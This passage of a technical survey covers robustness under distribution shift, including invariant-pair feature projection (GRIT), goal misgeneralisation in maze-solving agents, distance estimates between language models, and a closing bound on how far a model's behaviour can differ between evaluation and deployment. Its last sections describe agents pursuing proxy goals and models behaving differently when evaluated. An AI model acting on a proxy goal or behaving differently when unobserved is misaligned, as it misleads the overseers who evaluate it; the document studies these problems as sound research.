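| IRM at rate 0.9 (unseen) | 15.2% | 57.4% |

They also swapped the colours of the test images, which directly tests sensitivity to colour. At rate 0.9, the swap changed ERM's accuracy by 57 points after training on the closer pair and by 27 points after training on the more distant pair.

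The improvement is real, but the distance between the environments cannot be its cause for ERM. ERM trains only on the pooled data, and equal amounts of data at rates 0.1 and 0.5 give the same pool as two identical environments at 0.3. The pooled rate rose from 0.15 to 0.30, so colour became a worse predictor. In the two-bit version, the digit rule would then be optimal and 75% accurate in every environment. The networks probably kept using colour because they classify digits imperfectly. Greyscale networks in the same study were only about 65% accurate, whereas colour agrees with 70% of the pooled labels.

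Zheng and Teng tested their explanation by keeping the first rate at 0.1 and raising the second in steps. Accuracy at rate 0.9 rose from 28% to 56%. But each step raised both the average rate and the distance, so their significant regression coefficient cannot separate the two. Their regression example has the same problem. ERM gives an unstable feature less weight as it becomes noisier on average, and identical environments with the same average noise would have the same effect.

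Their theorem does not support the claim either. It considers $E$ environments with noise-free labels, where the KL divergence between any two is at most $\alpha$. With probability $1-\eta$, the share of environments in which an estimate differs from the true labelling function by at least a small amount is supposedly at most

$$1-\frac{\alpha+\ln2}{\ln(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2E}},$$

as long as $E\ge2e^{\alpha}+1$. The limit falls as $\alpha$ rises, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. However, $\alpha$ is only a ceiling on the divergence, and identical environments satisfy any ceiling.

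The theorem is also stated for any estimate, including one that ignores the data. Suppose 1,001 identical environments label every input 1 and the estimate always answers 0, so it is wrong in every environment. With the highest permitted $\alpha$ and $\eta=0.05$, the formula caps the share of environments with an error at 4%, so the theorem is false as stated. The fraction in the formula resembles the one in Fano's inequality, a classical result that gives a *lower* limit on error. A second theorem, for noisy labels, has the same form and the same flaw.

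If labels are noise-free and the KL divergence is finite, all environments must also label shared inputs identically, which leaves only covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* proves that, with enough data, ERM already reaches the ideal predictor in that setting, whether or not the environments are far apart. The experiments also fall outside the theorem, because the KL divergence between rates 0.1 and 0.5 is as high as 0.51. The condition requires at least five environments for that value, and the experiments used two. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that they did not strictly enforce the condition, because they wanted to test the general argument rather than the theorems.

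Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report a similar pattern on synthetic data. As they reduced the diversity of the training environments in four steps, ERM's test accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.2%, and their method's fell from 73.9% to 57.2%. They used accuracy on the test environment to choose their method's penalty weight, which favours their method in the comparison with ERM but doesn't affect ERM's decline. Lower diversity may have changed the pooled data here too.

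Separation has a clearer benefit for methods that use environment labels. In Zheng and Teng's experiment, IRM was 13 points less accurate than ERM at rate 0.9 with the closer training pair, but 8 points more accurate with the more distant pair. The slope of the expansion function for Colored MNIST may explain this. With training rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the slope is 0.8/0.4 = 2 instead of 8, so a feature with a training variation of 0.01 can vary by at most 0.02 across all three environments instead of 0.08.

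Extrapolating risks also becomes more reliable when the training rates are farther apart. With the closer pair, the weights for rate 0.9 are 8 and −7, so errors of 0.01 in both risk estimates can add up to 0.15. With the more distant pair, the weights are 2 for the risk at 0.5 and −1 for the risk at 0.1, so the same errors add up to at most 0.03.

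## Removing unstable directions with invariant pairs

Identifying unstable features by comparing environments can require more training environments than most datasets have. Sometimes a developer already knows of a change that should not affect the answer, such as a new background behind the same bird, and can collect examples of it. An *invariant pair* is two inputs that share everything relevant to the task and differ in something the predictor should ignore. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to find and remove the unstable directions among a network's features. Its other examples include photographs of one car model from different angles and similar tissue samples from one patient under different microscopes.

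### From pairs to a predictor

GRIT (Geometric Robustness Invariant Training) starts with a network that someone has already trained and leaves it unchanged. The network turns each input into a vector $z$ of $d$ features. The method then has four steps:

1. For each of $k$ pairs, subtract one feature vector from the other to get a difference $\delta_j$.
2. Compute the pair covariance $\widetilde\Sigma=\frac1k\sum_j\delta_j\delta_j^\top$ and find its leading eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the pairs differ most.
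3. Remove the component of every feature vector along the first $r$ of these directions.
4. Fit a predictor to the remaining features, using the labelled training data.

Suppose there are two features and three pairs, with differences (0.2, 2), (−0.2, 2) and (0, 1). The average squared difference is 0.027 along the first feature and 3 along the second, and the cross terms cancel. With $r=1$, GRIT removes the second feature. The small differences in the first feature do not change the leading direction.

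Any predictor fitted after the projection gives the same output for two inputs whose features differ only along the removed directions. The pairs need no labels, and the developer chooses $r$ by accuracy on validation data. Since the projection comes before training, it works with ordinary ERM as well as with IRMv1 or V-REx.

An older way to use such data is *prediction consistency*, which adds a penalty when a model's predictions differ within a pair. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) applies this idea to groups of inputs that share an identity. For a linear score $w^\top z$, a quadratic version of the penalty is

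$$\frac{\kappa}{k}\sum_j(w^\top\delta_j)^2=\kappa\,w^\top\widetilde\Sigma\,w.$$

In the example this equals $\kappa\,(0.027\,w_1^2+3\,w_2^2)$. The penalty discourages use of the second feature without ruling it out, and slightly discourages use of the first. Doubling the differences in the second feature would quadruple its penalty, but GRIT would remove the same direction.

### A bound based on movement

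Bai and colleagues assume that the feature space splits into a stable subspace, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and an unstable subspace perpendicular to it. For labels of −1 and 1, they use the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w^\top z})$, which is the logarithmic loss written in terms of the score. Let $w_U$ be the part of $w$ in the unstable subspace, and call its length $\|w_U\|$ the unstable weight. Their bound is

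$$R_{\text{test}}(w)\le R_{\text{train}}(w)+C(w)+\rho\,\|w_U\|.$$

The terms $C(w)$ and $\rho$ are defined using a hypothetical *bridge* distribution. It takes stable features and labels from the training environment, then draws unstable features conditional on them as in the test environment. $C(w)$ is the absolute difference between the test risk and the bridge risk, which arises only because stable features occur with different frequencies in the two distributions. The shift size $\rho$ bounds how much the distribution of unstable features differs between training and the bridge.

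To prove the last term, link each training example to a bridge example with the same stable features and label, and let $\Delta$ be the movement of the unstable features. The score changes by $w^\top\Delta$, which equals $w_U^\top\Delta$ because $\Delta$ has no stable part. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so the loss changes by at most $|w_U^\top\Delta|$. Averaging over examples gives

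$$R_{\text{bridge}}(w)-R_{\text{train}}(w)\le\mathbb{E}\,|w_U^\top\Delta|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(w_U^\top\Delta)^2}\le\rho\,\|w_U\|.$$

The second inequality holds because an average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square. The third follows from the definition of $\rho$, an upper bound on the root-mean-square movement along any single unstable direction. The step from the bridge to the test environment adds at most $C(w)$, which completes the proof.

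If the shift size $\rho$ is 2 and the unstable weight is 0.3, the unstable features add at most 0.6 to the risk. That is a lot for a logistic loss, since a model that always answers "50%" has a risk of only 0.693. Reducing the unstable weight to 0.03 would lower the bound to 0.06 for the same shift. The developer can benefit from this reduction without knowing $\rho$, but needs it to calculate the bound.

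The factor of 1 in front of $\rho\,\|w_U\|$ is the smallest for which the limit holds for every predictor. For a predictor that exactly minimises the training risk after the projection, Bai and colleagues prove that the limit can be lowered from $a=\rho\,\|w_U\|$ to $a/2+a^2/8$ whenever the latter is smaller. In the example, this lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.345.

### Distance moved versus overlap

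The last term has the same form as the TV sensitivity bound, with the distance that features move in place of the TV. A *transport distance* is the lowest average cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into another. If the cost is the distance moved, this is the Wasserstein distance. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) notes that TV is also a transport distance, with a cost of 1 for any movement, however short.

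*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares a distribution with all its probability at 0 to another with all its probability at 10. The Wasserstein distance between them is 10. Moving the second distribution to 0.1 reduces the Wasserstein distance to 0.1, but the TV distance stays at 1. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) makes the same point with distributions on two parallel lines. As the lines approach each other, the Wasserstein distance goes to zero but the TV distance does not.

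This helps with the camera whose pictures are all slightly darker than the training pictures, where the basic inequality is vacuous. If the only change is that an unstable brightness feature moves by 0.1, and the predictor gives it a weight of 0.3, the transport bound limits the rise in logistic risk to 0.03. The 0–1 loss has no similar bound without further assumptions, because a tiny movement across the decision boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But every wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so the error rate is at most the logistic risk divided by 0.693.

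A smaller TV does not imply a smaller Wasserstein distance. If half the probability moves by 1, the TV and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.5. If a quarter moves by 10, the TV falls to 0.25 and the Wasserstein distance rises to 2.5. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives another example of such a reversal. But *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that the Wasserstein distance is at most $D$ times the TV when all points lie within a distance $D$ of one another. The shift size $\rho$ is more sensitive to rare large movements than the average movement is. If 1% of images move by 10 units and the rest stay put, the average movement is 0.1 but $\rho$ is 1.

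The TV sensitivity bound can be tighter than the transport bound when a feature jumps between a few values. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with both bits coded as −1 and 1, the best logistic predictor for the pooled training data gives colour a weight of 1.73. Colour flips on 75% of images between training and test, and each flip moves it by 2, so the average movement is 1.5 and the transport bound on the rise in risk is 2.60. The TV sensitivity bound is 1.85, and the true rise is 1.03.

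Researchers used transport distances for adaptation before GRIT. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) relates training and test error through the Wasserstein distance, assuming both environments share one labelling function. It replaces the discriminator of domain-adversarial training with this distance, on the grounds that a discriminator can leave the feature extractor with almost no gradient, while the Wasserstein distance still provides a useful one. This method reduces the distance between the training and test feature distributions, and it needs test inputs to measure that distance. GRIT instead reduces the predictor's response to the shift, which requires only the invariant pairs.

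### How many pairs, and how clean

Real pairs also differ in unintended ways. Bai and colleagues model each difference as a clean part in the unstable subspace plus random noise with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. On average, the noise adds $\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue of the pair covariance, so the unstable directions still have the largest eigenvalues. But with finitely many pairs, random fluctuations rotate the leading directions away from the unstable subspace.

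The amount of rotation depends on the *weakest clean signal* $g$, the average squared clean difference along the unstable direction that the pairs vary least. Let $s=\sigma/\sqrt g$ be the noise relative to that signal, and let $t=(d+\ln(1/\eta))/k$, where $\eta$ is the allowed failure rate. If GRIT removes at least as many directions as the unstable subspace has, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the fitted predictor $w_r$ satisfies

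$$R_{\text{test}}(w_r)\le R^*_{\text{stable}}+C(w_r)+L\,\|E\,w^*\|+K\bigl[(s+s^2)\sqrt t+s^2t\bigr].$$

$R^*_{\text{stable}}$ is the lowest training risk of any linear predictor that uses only stable features, and $w^*$ is the predictor that achieves it. $R^*_{\text{stable}}$ is the irreducible invariant risk for linear predictors, measured in the training environment, and more pairs cannot lower it. $C(w_r)$ is the added risk from a change in the stable features, which the pairs do not control either.

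The term $L\,\|E\,w^*\|$ accounts for the effect of removing too many directions. $E$ projects onto the surplus directions, and $L$ is the root-mean-square size of the training features along their largest direction. If $L$ is 1 and the part of $w^*$ in the surplus directions has length 0.4, the term is 0.4. It is zero if the best stable predictor does not use those directions. The actual effect can be much smaller than this term. When GRIT has found the unstable subspace exactly, a sharper result limits the rise in training risk in this example to $L^2\times0.4^2/8=0.02$.

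The last term covers errors in the estimated subspace, since these can remove useful stable information and leave some unstable weight in the predictor. The factor $K$ grows with the length of $w^*$ and with the shift size times the length of $w_r$, and includes an unspecified constant. For large $k$ the bracket shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Bai and colleagues also construct problems in which GRIT's excess risk is of this order with probability at least 1/64, so no analysis could prove a faster rate for GRIT at high confidence.

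The theorem does not cover removing too few directions, which can be much worse. In one example, a stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and test. An unstable feature agrees 95% of the time in training and 5% at test, but it varies less between pairs than the other unstable features. GRIT removes the others first, so if $r$ is too small, it leaves this one in. The fitted predictor is then wrong on 5% of training inputs and 95% of test inputs, even though the pairs contain no noise.

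For prediction consistency, their bound has a different weakness. Pair noise makes the penalty act on stable directions too, and a larger penalty weight $\kappa$ increases that cost while it reduces the unstable weight. At the best $\kappa$, the two costs in the bound add up to

$$\frac{\sigma\,\rho\,\|w^*\|}{2\sqrt{g+\sigma^2}},$$

which does not depend on the number of pairs. With $\sigma=0.1$, $g=1$, $\rho=2$ and $\|w^*\|=1$, it is about 0.10. Because this is an upper limit, the actual cost may be lower.

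### Varying the number and quality of pairs

Bai and colleagues tested these predictions on CueMNIST, a dataset of digits with two added colour cues. Each cue matches the label with probability 0.95 in training, and the test reverses both. They built the 96 features so that the unstable subspace was known to have two dimensions, and they added artificial noise to the pair differences. In each of ten repetitions, they trained every predictor on the same 3,000 labelled examples. GRIT always removed two directions.

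The next table compares the theorem's bracket, calculated for $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.1$, with the measured results. The subspace error is the largest component of any unstable direction that the projection leaves in place. It ranges from 0, when the estimate is perfect, to 1, when the projection leaves an entire unstable direction in place.

| Pairs | Weakest clean signal | Bracket in the theorem | Subspace error | Test accuracy |
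|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 60.5% |
| 256 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 75.9% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 80.0% |
| 256 | 1/64 | 1.14 | 0.535 | 3.4% |

The bracket tracks the error closely when the signal is strong. Removing the true subspace gives an accuracy of 80.3%, so using 4,096 pairs is almost as good as knowing that subspace exactly. The last row shows that the number of pairs alone is a poor guide to how well a collection works. Its 256 pairs include both cues, but one cue changes so little that the noise hides it. When the pairs left out one cue entirely, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

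Prediction consistency reached 63.8% accuracy with 64 pairs, better than GRIT, and it also did better with 256 much noisier pairs. A soft penalty does less damage than removing the wrong directions. But prediction consistency's accuracy was 71.6% with 256 pairs and 71.4% with 4,096, which is consistent with a loss of accuracy that more pairs do not remove. The comparison is not conclusive, because the best penalty was the strongest one tested in nine of the ten repetitions with 4,096 pairs, and a stronger one might have done better.

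### Digits and birds

To test more realistic features, Bai and colleagues used the 512 features output by a frozen CLIP network, which had been trained on images and their captions. ColoredMNIST-INV adds 256 pairs to Colored MNIST, each showing one training digit in both colours. In Waterbirds-INV, the task is to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds, when most landbirds in training appear on land and most waterbirds on water. They made the pairs for this dataset by pasting 240 birds onto the opposite background. Every method was trained on 4,795 labelled images, which included both images of each pair.

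They combined GRIT and prediction consistency with eight training objectives and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows four of the eight. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group of training examples that currently has the highest risk. The Waterbirds figures are accuracies on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Dataset and use of pairs | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | GroupDRO |
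|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no pairs | 17.02% | 59.89% | 54.83% | 30.90% |
| Digits, consistency | 57.16% | 61.28% | 59.98% | 61.51% |
| Digits, GRIT | 67.89% | 70.27% | 68.20% | 68.01% |
| Birds, no pairs | 52.69% | 47.78% | 48.27% | 79.83% |
| Birds, consistency | 66.84% | 77.86% | 78.09% | 81.66% |
| Birds, GRIT | 70.09% | 78.78% | 80.99% | 81.91% |

GRIT improved all eight objectives on both datasets. Prediction consistency is a fairer comparison because it uses the same pairs, and GRIT had the higher average in 15 of 16 cases, though its lead for GroupDRO on Waterbirds-INV was only 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.95. On the digits, ERM with GRIT came within about 7 points of the 75% ceiling for a predictor that ignores colour.

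GroupDRO without pairs did better than ERM with GRIT on the birds, where its groups record each bird's background and so already give it information about the unstable feature. On the digits, where its groups record only the label and the training environment, it reached 30.90%. Pairs are therefore most useful when nobody has recorded the unstable attribute.

The validation data also helped all methods. On ColoredMNIST-INV, the data included images whose colour disagreed with the label 30% of the time, more often than in either training environment. On Waterbirds-INV, the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires background labels for the validation images.

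### Two unstable features at once

UrbanCars contains composite images of urban and country cars. Both the background and an object beside the car match the car type 95% of the time in training. Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs of images, each pair differing in either the background or the object, and varied the proportion of the two kinds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the eight combinations of car type, background and object.

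| Pairs used | Misleading background only | Misleading object only | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 background, 128 object | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Pairs that changed only the background made the predictor less accurate than ERM when the object was misleading, probably because it relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. Mixing the two types of pairs lowered accuracy somewhat on each single change but raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points over the better single type. Prediction consistency also had higher worst-group accuracy with mixed pairs (68.3%) than with either single type.

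The benefit of mixing depended on how the researchers chose the settings. The figures above come from choosing them by worst-group validation accuracy. When the researchers instead weighted the validation groups by their frequency in training, mixed pairs reached 51.7%, compared with 49.3% for background pairs and 44.0% for object pairs.

Ignoring both features also lowers accuracy on images like those in training. ERM with GRIT's optimiser settings was 96.8% accurate on the training mix of groups and 25.8% accurate when both background and object were misleading. GRIT with mixed pairs was 89.3% and 74.8% accurate, respectively. If a share $q$ of future images had both features misleading and the rest followed the training mix, GRIT would be more accurate on average when $q$ was above about 13%.

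### What the method requires

GRIT can remove only directions that the fixed network provides. If the network combines bird shape and background in the same features, a projection removes some of both. Unstable variation can also cover many directions. In UrbanCars, 151 of the 512 directions account for 90% of the squared differences between background pairs, and 166 do so for object pairs. These two sets overlap strongly, so GRIT cannot remove background and object as two separate directions.

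The requirement that stable information lie in a linear subspace is harder to relax than the use of a linear predictor. A non-linear predictor can use the same projected features and still ignore the removed directions. But if the stable information is, for example, the product of two features, both features may be unstable by themselves, and no linear projection isolates their product. Bai and colleagues leave that case to future work.

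Whoever supplies the pairs must also know what should not affect the prediction and be able to vary it without changing anything that should. If editing the bird images also changed the shape of the beak, GRIT could remove beak shape from the features, and more pairs of the same kind would make it do so more consistently. The theorem excludes such errors by assuming that the noise has mean zero and is equally strong in every direction. Bai and colleagues did not establish that the CLIP features meet these assumptions, so the bound does not guarantee the accuracies they measured.

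## Agents and language models in deployment

The predictors discussed so far give one answer per input. An agent takes a sequence of actions, and a language model writes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The basic inequality still holds when each outcome is a whole situation or a whole text, but the TV distance between training and deployment is then often close to 1.

### Rare levels and the ratio bound

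Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn from rewards in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that always heads for the corner earns almost as much reward in training as one that heads for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner policy still navigates well, but to the wrong place. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent stays capable in new situations but its behaviour fits a *proxy goal* instead of the intended one.

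Each maze layout is a *level*. A policy's *regret* on a level is the highest achievable total reward minus the policy's own, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A level *distinguishes* the two goals if some policy optimal for the proxy has regret above a fixed threshold $C$ under the intended goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on such a level can't discourage the proxy.

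Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the goals, and deployment has only those levels, in the same relative proportions as in training. The total-variation distance between training and deployment is then $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the average training regret is 0.001, the basic inequality bounds deployment regret by 0.001 + 0.98 = 0.981, which is nearly vacuous.

A much lower limit follows from splitting the average training regret $\epsilon$ into the average $G_D$ on distinguishing levels and the average $G_N$ on the others:

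$$\epsilon=\alpha\,G_D+(1-\alpha)\,G_N\ge\alpha\,G_D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G_D\le\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds because regret is never negative. In the example, this *ratio bound* limits the deployment regret to 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. The bound is exact when all of a policy's regret comes from distinguishing levels. If only a share $\beta$ of deployment levels distinguish the goals, where $\beta\ge\alpha$ and the proportions within each kind of level are unchanged, the bound becomes $\beta\epsilon/\alpha$.

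The same argument works for any non-negative loss. The test risk is at most the training risk times the largest ratio of an outcome's test probability to its training probability. On Colored MNIST this ratio is 0.90/0.15 = 6. The bound for the colour rule is therefore 6 × 0.15 = 0.90, which is exactly its test risk, but the bound for the digit rule is 1.5, which is vacuous. A ratio bound is therefore most useful when the training risk is close to zero.

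To calculate the bound, a developer needs a lower bound on $\alpha$ but doesn't have to identify the distinguishing levels. The assumption about proportions matters more. If deployment consists only of one kind of level that makes up 1% of the distinguishing levels, that kind's training share is 0.0002 and the bound becomes 5. If $\alpha$ is zero, training regret gives no bound.

### When a low average regret is not enough

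The additive bound and the ratio bound both become vacuous once $\epsilon$ reaches $\alpha$. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues proves that complete failure is then possible. If $\alpha\le\epsilon$, some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best training reward, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and has a deployment regret above $\beta C$. Their example is a policy that follows the proxy on every level and has a regret above $C$ wherever the goals differ. In training, its regret is zero on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the remaining share $\alpha$, so its average regret is at most $\alpha$. The theorem shows that a nearly optimal average reward does not rule out this policy, but it does not show that training will find it.

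Their alternative is to minimise the highest average regret over all distributions of levels. In principle, an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on them. Their second theorem states that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on *every* distribution over the specified levels. This holds because the policy can observe the level, so a single policy can be optimal on all of them and the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero.

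This guarantee does not depend on $\alpha$ or on TV. If we treat each level as an environment, the regrets all lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, so the range in the environment-mix bound is at most $\epsilon$, and even a TV of 1 can change the expected regret by at most $\epsilon$. If the adversary is imperfect but always chooses a level whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the limit rises only to $\epsilon+\eta$.

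The limit can be much weaker when the policy cannot observe the level. Suppose two levels look identical, but only "left" earns a reward of 1 in the first and only "right" does in the second. The minimax policy chooses at random, which gives the lowest possible maximum regret, 0.5. If deployment contains only the first level, always choosing "left" would have no regret, but the minimax policy would still have a regret of 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the theorem to account for this difference.

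They also assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The guarantee for minimising the worst regret does not extend to maximising the worst reward. Some levels offer little reward to any policy, so an adversary that looks for low rewards can concentrate on those instead of on levels where the policy follows the wrong goal.

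### Experiments with rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training levels in the third world have 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and measured rewards on distinguishing levels.

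Ordinary training, which drew levels from the fixed training distribution, led to goal misgeneralisation in the corner and keys worlds until the share reached about 10%. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent it. In the earlier CoinRun experiment that they cite, where an agent runs towards a coin, 2% or less was enough. The ratio bound is compatible with all these results. A policy that fails completely on 1% of levels has an average regret of only 0.01, so whether training removes the failure depends on how close to optimal the policy gets.

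The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. In the corner world, all of them generalised correctly at a share of 1%. The most flexible, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. When it could use each level's true maximum reward, it was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. These methods raise the share of distinguishing levels in the policy's training data. Raising it from 1% to 50%, for example, would reduce the factor $1/\alpha$ from 100 to 2.

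Regret-based methods fail when the adversary cannot find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if training started with no distinguishing levels, none appeared later. When its changes could create them, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when it started with none. Regret is also difficult to estimate. Without access to the true maximum reward for a level, the methods used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on it. In the keys world, agents seldom obtained a high reward on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

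### Scoring fixed responses

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares evaluating a language model on responses it generates with evaluating it on a fixed collection of responses. Many preference datasets pair each prompt with two candidate responses and a label for the better one. But only the model's own responses show whether it tends to ask a clarifying question, refuse or answer tentatively.

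Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y|x)$ the probability of that response in the collection. If the prompts are the same, the basic inequality gives

$$|R_{\text{own}}-R_{\text{fixed}}|\le B\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x),q(\cdot|x)\bigr).$$

If the two response distributions are 0.1 apart for nine prompts in ten and 0.9 apart for the rest, the average TV is 0.18, and a loss between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.18 on average. (Razeghi's version has an unnecessary extra factor of 2.)

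This bound is usually vacuous for complete texts. If the collection has two responses per prompt and the model's total probability of writing one of them word for word is one in a million, the TV is at least 0.999999. The bound can be useful when the loss depends only on the type of response. Suppose that, for every prompt, half the collected responses are answers and half are refusals, while the model answers 70% of the time, refuses 20% and asks for clarification 10%. The TV between types is then 0.3, and by the data processing inequality it cannot exceed the TV between texts.

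Under Razeghi's definition, the risk on fixed responses is the same for every model. If the model ranks the candidate responses instead, the loss depends on its rankings, but the bound does not connect those rankings to the responses the model would write. The bound fits better when a developer reuses scores for an older model's responses to judge a newer version, because the total-variation distance between the two versions limits the error.

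### Small differences over many tokens

Suppose the next-token distributions of two models differ by a TV of at most $\delta$ after every possible beginning of a text. We can generate a text from each model in parallel and link the draws. As long as the texts agree, the next tokens can be linked so that they differ with probability at most $\delta$. The texts therefore still agree after $n$ tokens with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$, and since TV is the smallest achievable probability of a difference,

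$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{texts})\le1-(1-\delta)^n.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001, the limit is 0.095 for 100 tokens, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 5,000. A construction in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can reach this limit. Both models repeat a neutral token, except that at each step each has a 0.001 chance of writing a different token, after which it writes only the neutral one. If the first model's other token is always "yes" and the second's is always "no", the texts differ whenever either word appears, which happens in 63% of texts of 1,000 tokens.

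However, the same difference per token can add up to far less. For example, one model might write "heads" or "tails" with equal probability at each step, while another writes "heads" with probability 0.501. The TV at each step is again 0.001, but the TV over 1,000 steps is only about 0.025, because random variation in the number of heads hides most of the difference. A per-token TV therefore gives an upper limit for the whole text but not an estimate.

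### What developers can estimate

No method can estimate TV from samples alone when the distributions are arbitrary, but a language model allows more than sampling. A developer can choose any beginning of a text and query the model for the next token or its probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Price and colleagues use this in the formula

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\pi}\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\mu(X)}{\pi(X)}\Bigr),$$

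where $\pi(X)$ and $\mu(X)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a text $X$. The right-hand side adds up $\pi(x)-\mu(x)$ over the texts that the first model favours, which is the TV. Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so 738 texts from the first model are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number of texts does not depend on their length, although longer texts need more queries.

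The resources required depend on the type of access. In the next table, $n$ is the number of tokens, $K$ the largest number of possible next tokens, $\nu$ the allowed error and $\sigma$ the relative noise in the probabilities. The formulas and the example leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The example uses $n = 500$, $K = 20$, $\nu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.019$.

| Result of each query | Number of queries | Example |
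|---|---|---|
| Exact next-token probabilities | $n/\nu^2$ | 200,000 |
| Noisy next-token probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\nu^2$ | 236,000 |
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\nu^2$ | 2 billion |

Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the table's first row by more than a constant factor. For sampled tokens, their lower bound on the number of queries is about $n$ times smaller than the table's figure, so a method that needs far fewer queries may exist.

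The same query does not always return the same probabilities. They can depend, for example, on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. If a developer ignores this noise, the estimated TV is too high, and even a model compared with itself appears to have changed. Averaging repeated queries reduces this error, provided the repetitions are close to independent.

Price and colleagues applied their method to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Both ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with identical weights, and chose each token from roughly the 20 most likely. For outputs of 500 tokens, the TV distance between the two programs was 0.586. About half of this came from texts containing a token that one program had excluded. The KL divergence is infinite in such cases, so Pinsker's inequality gives no bound on the TV distance.

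The estimate also depended on the batch size and the prompt. The original measurement processed 512 texts at a time. When the researchers recomputed the probabilities of the same texts, the estimate fell to 0.363 with batches of 256 and to 0.423 with batches of 1,024. It varied by a similar amount between prompts. They recommend stating the batch size and prompt with any reported distance, and computing probabilities exactly as the program does when it generates text.

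TV counts every difference in wording, so a value of 0.586 means that an error rate could rise by up to 59 percentage points, but is not evidence that it does. A developer who can already check answers for errors would do better to check a sample from each program. TV is more useful when the relevant loss is unknown, because it limits the change in every bounded loss.

The estimators cannot measure the distance to responses that people wrote, since nobody can query a human author for next-token probabilities. They also do not cover prompts outside the distribution that the developer tests. Estimating very small distances requires many more texts. The formula that gave 738 texts gives about 1.8 million for an error of 0.001.

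### Differences between evaluation and deployment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. Let $W$ be the setting, with evaluation and deployment equally likely, $Z$ the observations available to the model, and $A$ its action. The action depends on the setting only through the observations. The *mutual information* $I(Z;W)$ measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. It is zero if they have the same distribution in both, and with natural logarithms (in units called nats) it is at most $\ln2$, or 0.693. The bound is

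$$\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_D)\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;W)},$$

where $P_E$ and $P_D$ are the distributions of actions in evaluation and deployment.

For the proof, let $M$ be the equal mixture of $P_E$ and $P_D$. Because the settings are equally likely, the information that actions carry about the setting, $I(A;W)$, equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P_E$ and $P_D$, which is the average of their KL divergences to $M$. The mixture lies halfway between the two distributions, so its TV from each is $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_D)$. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_D)^2$, and so is their average. The data processing inequality gives $I(A;W)\le I(Z;W)$, and rearranging completes the proof.

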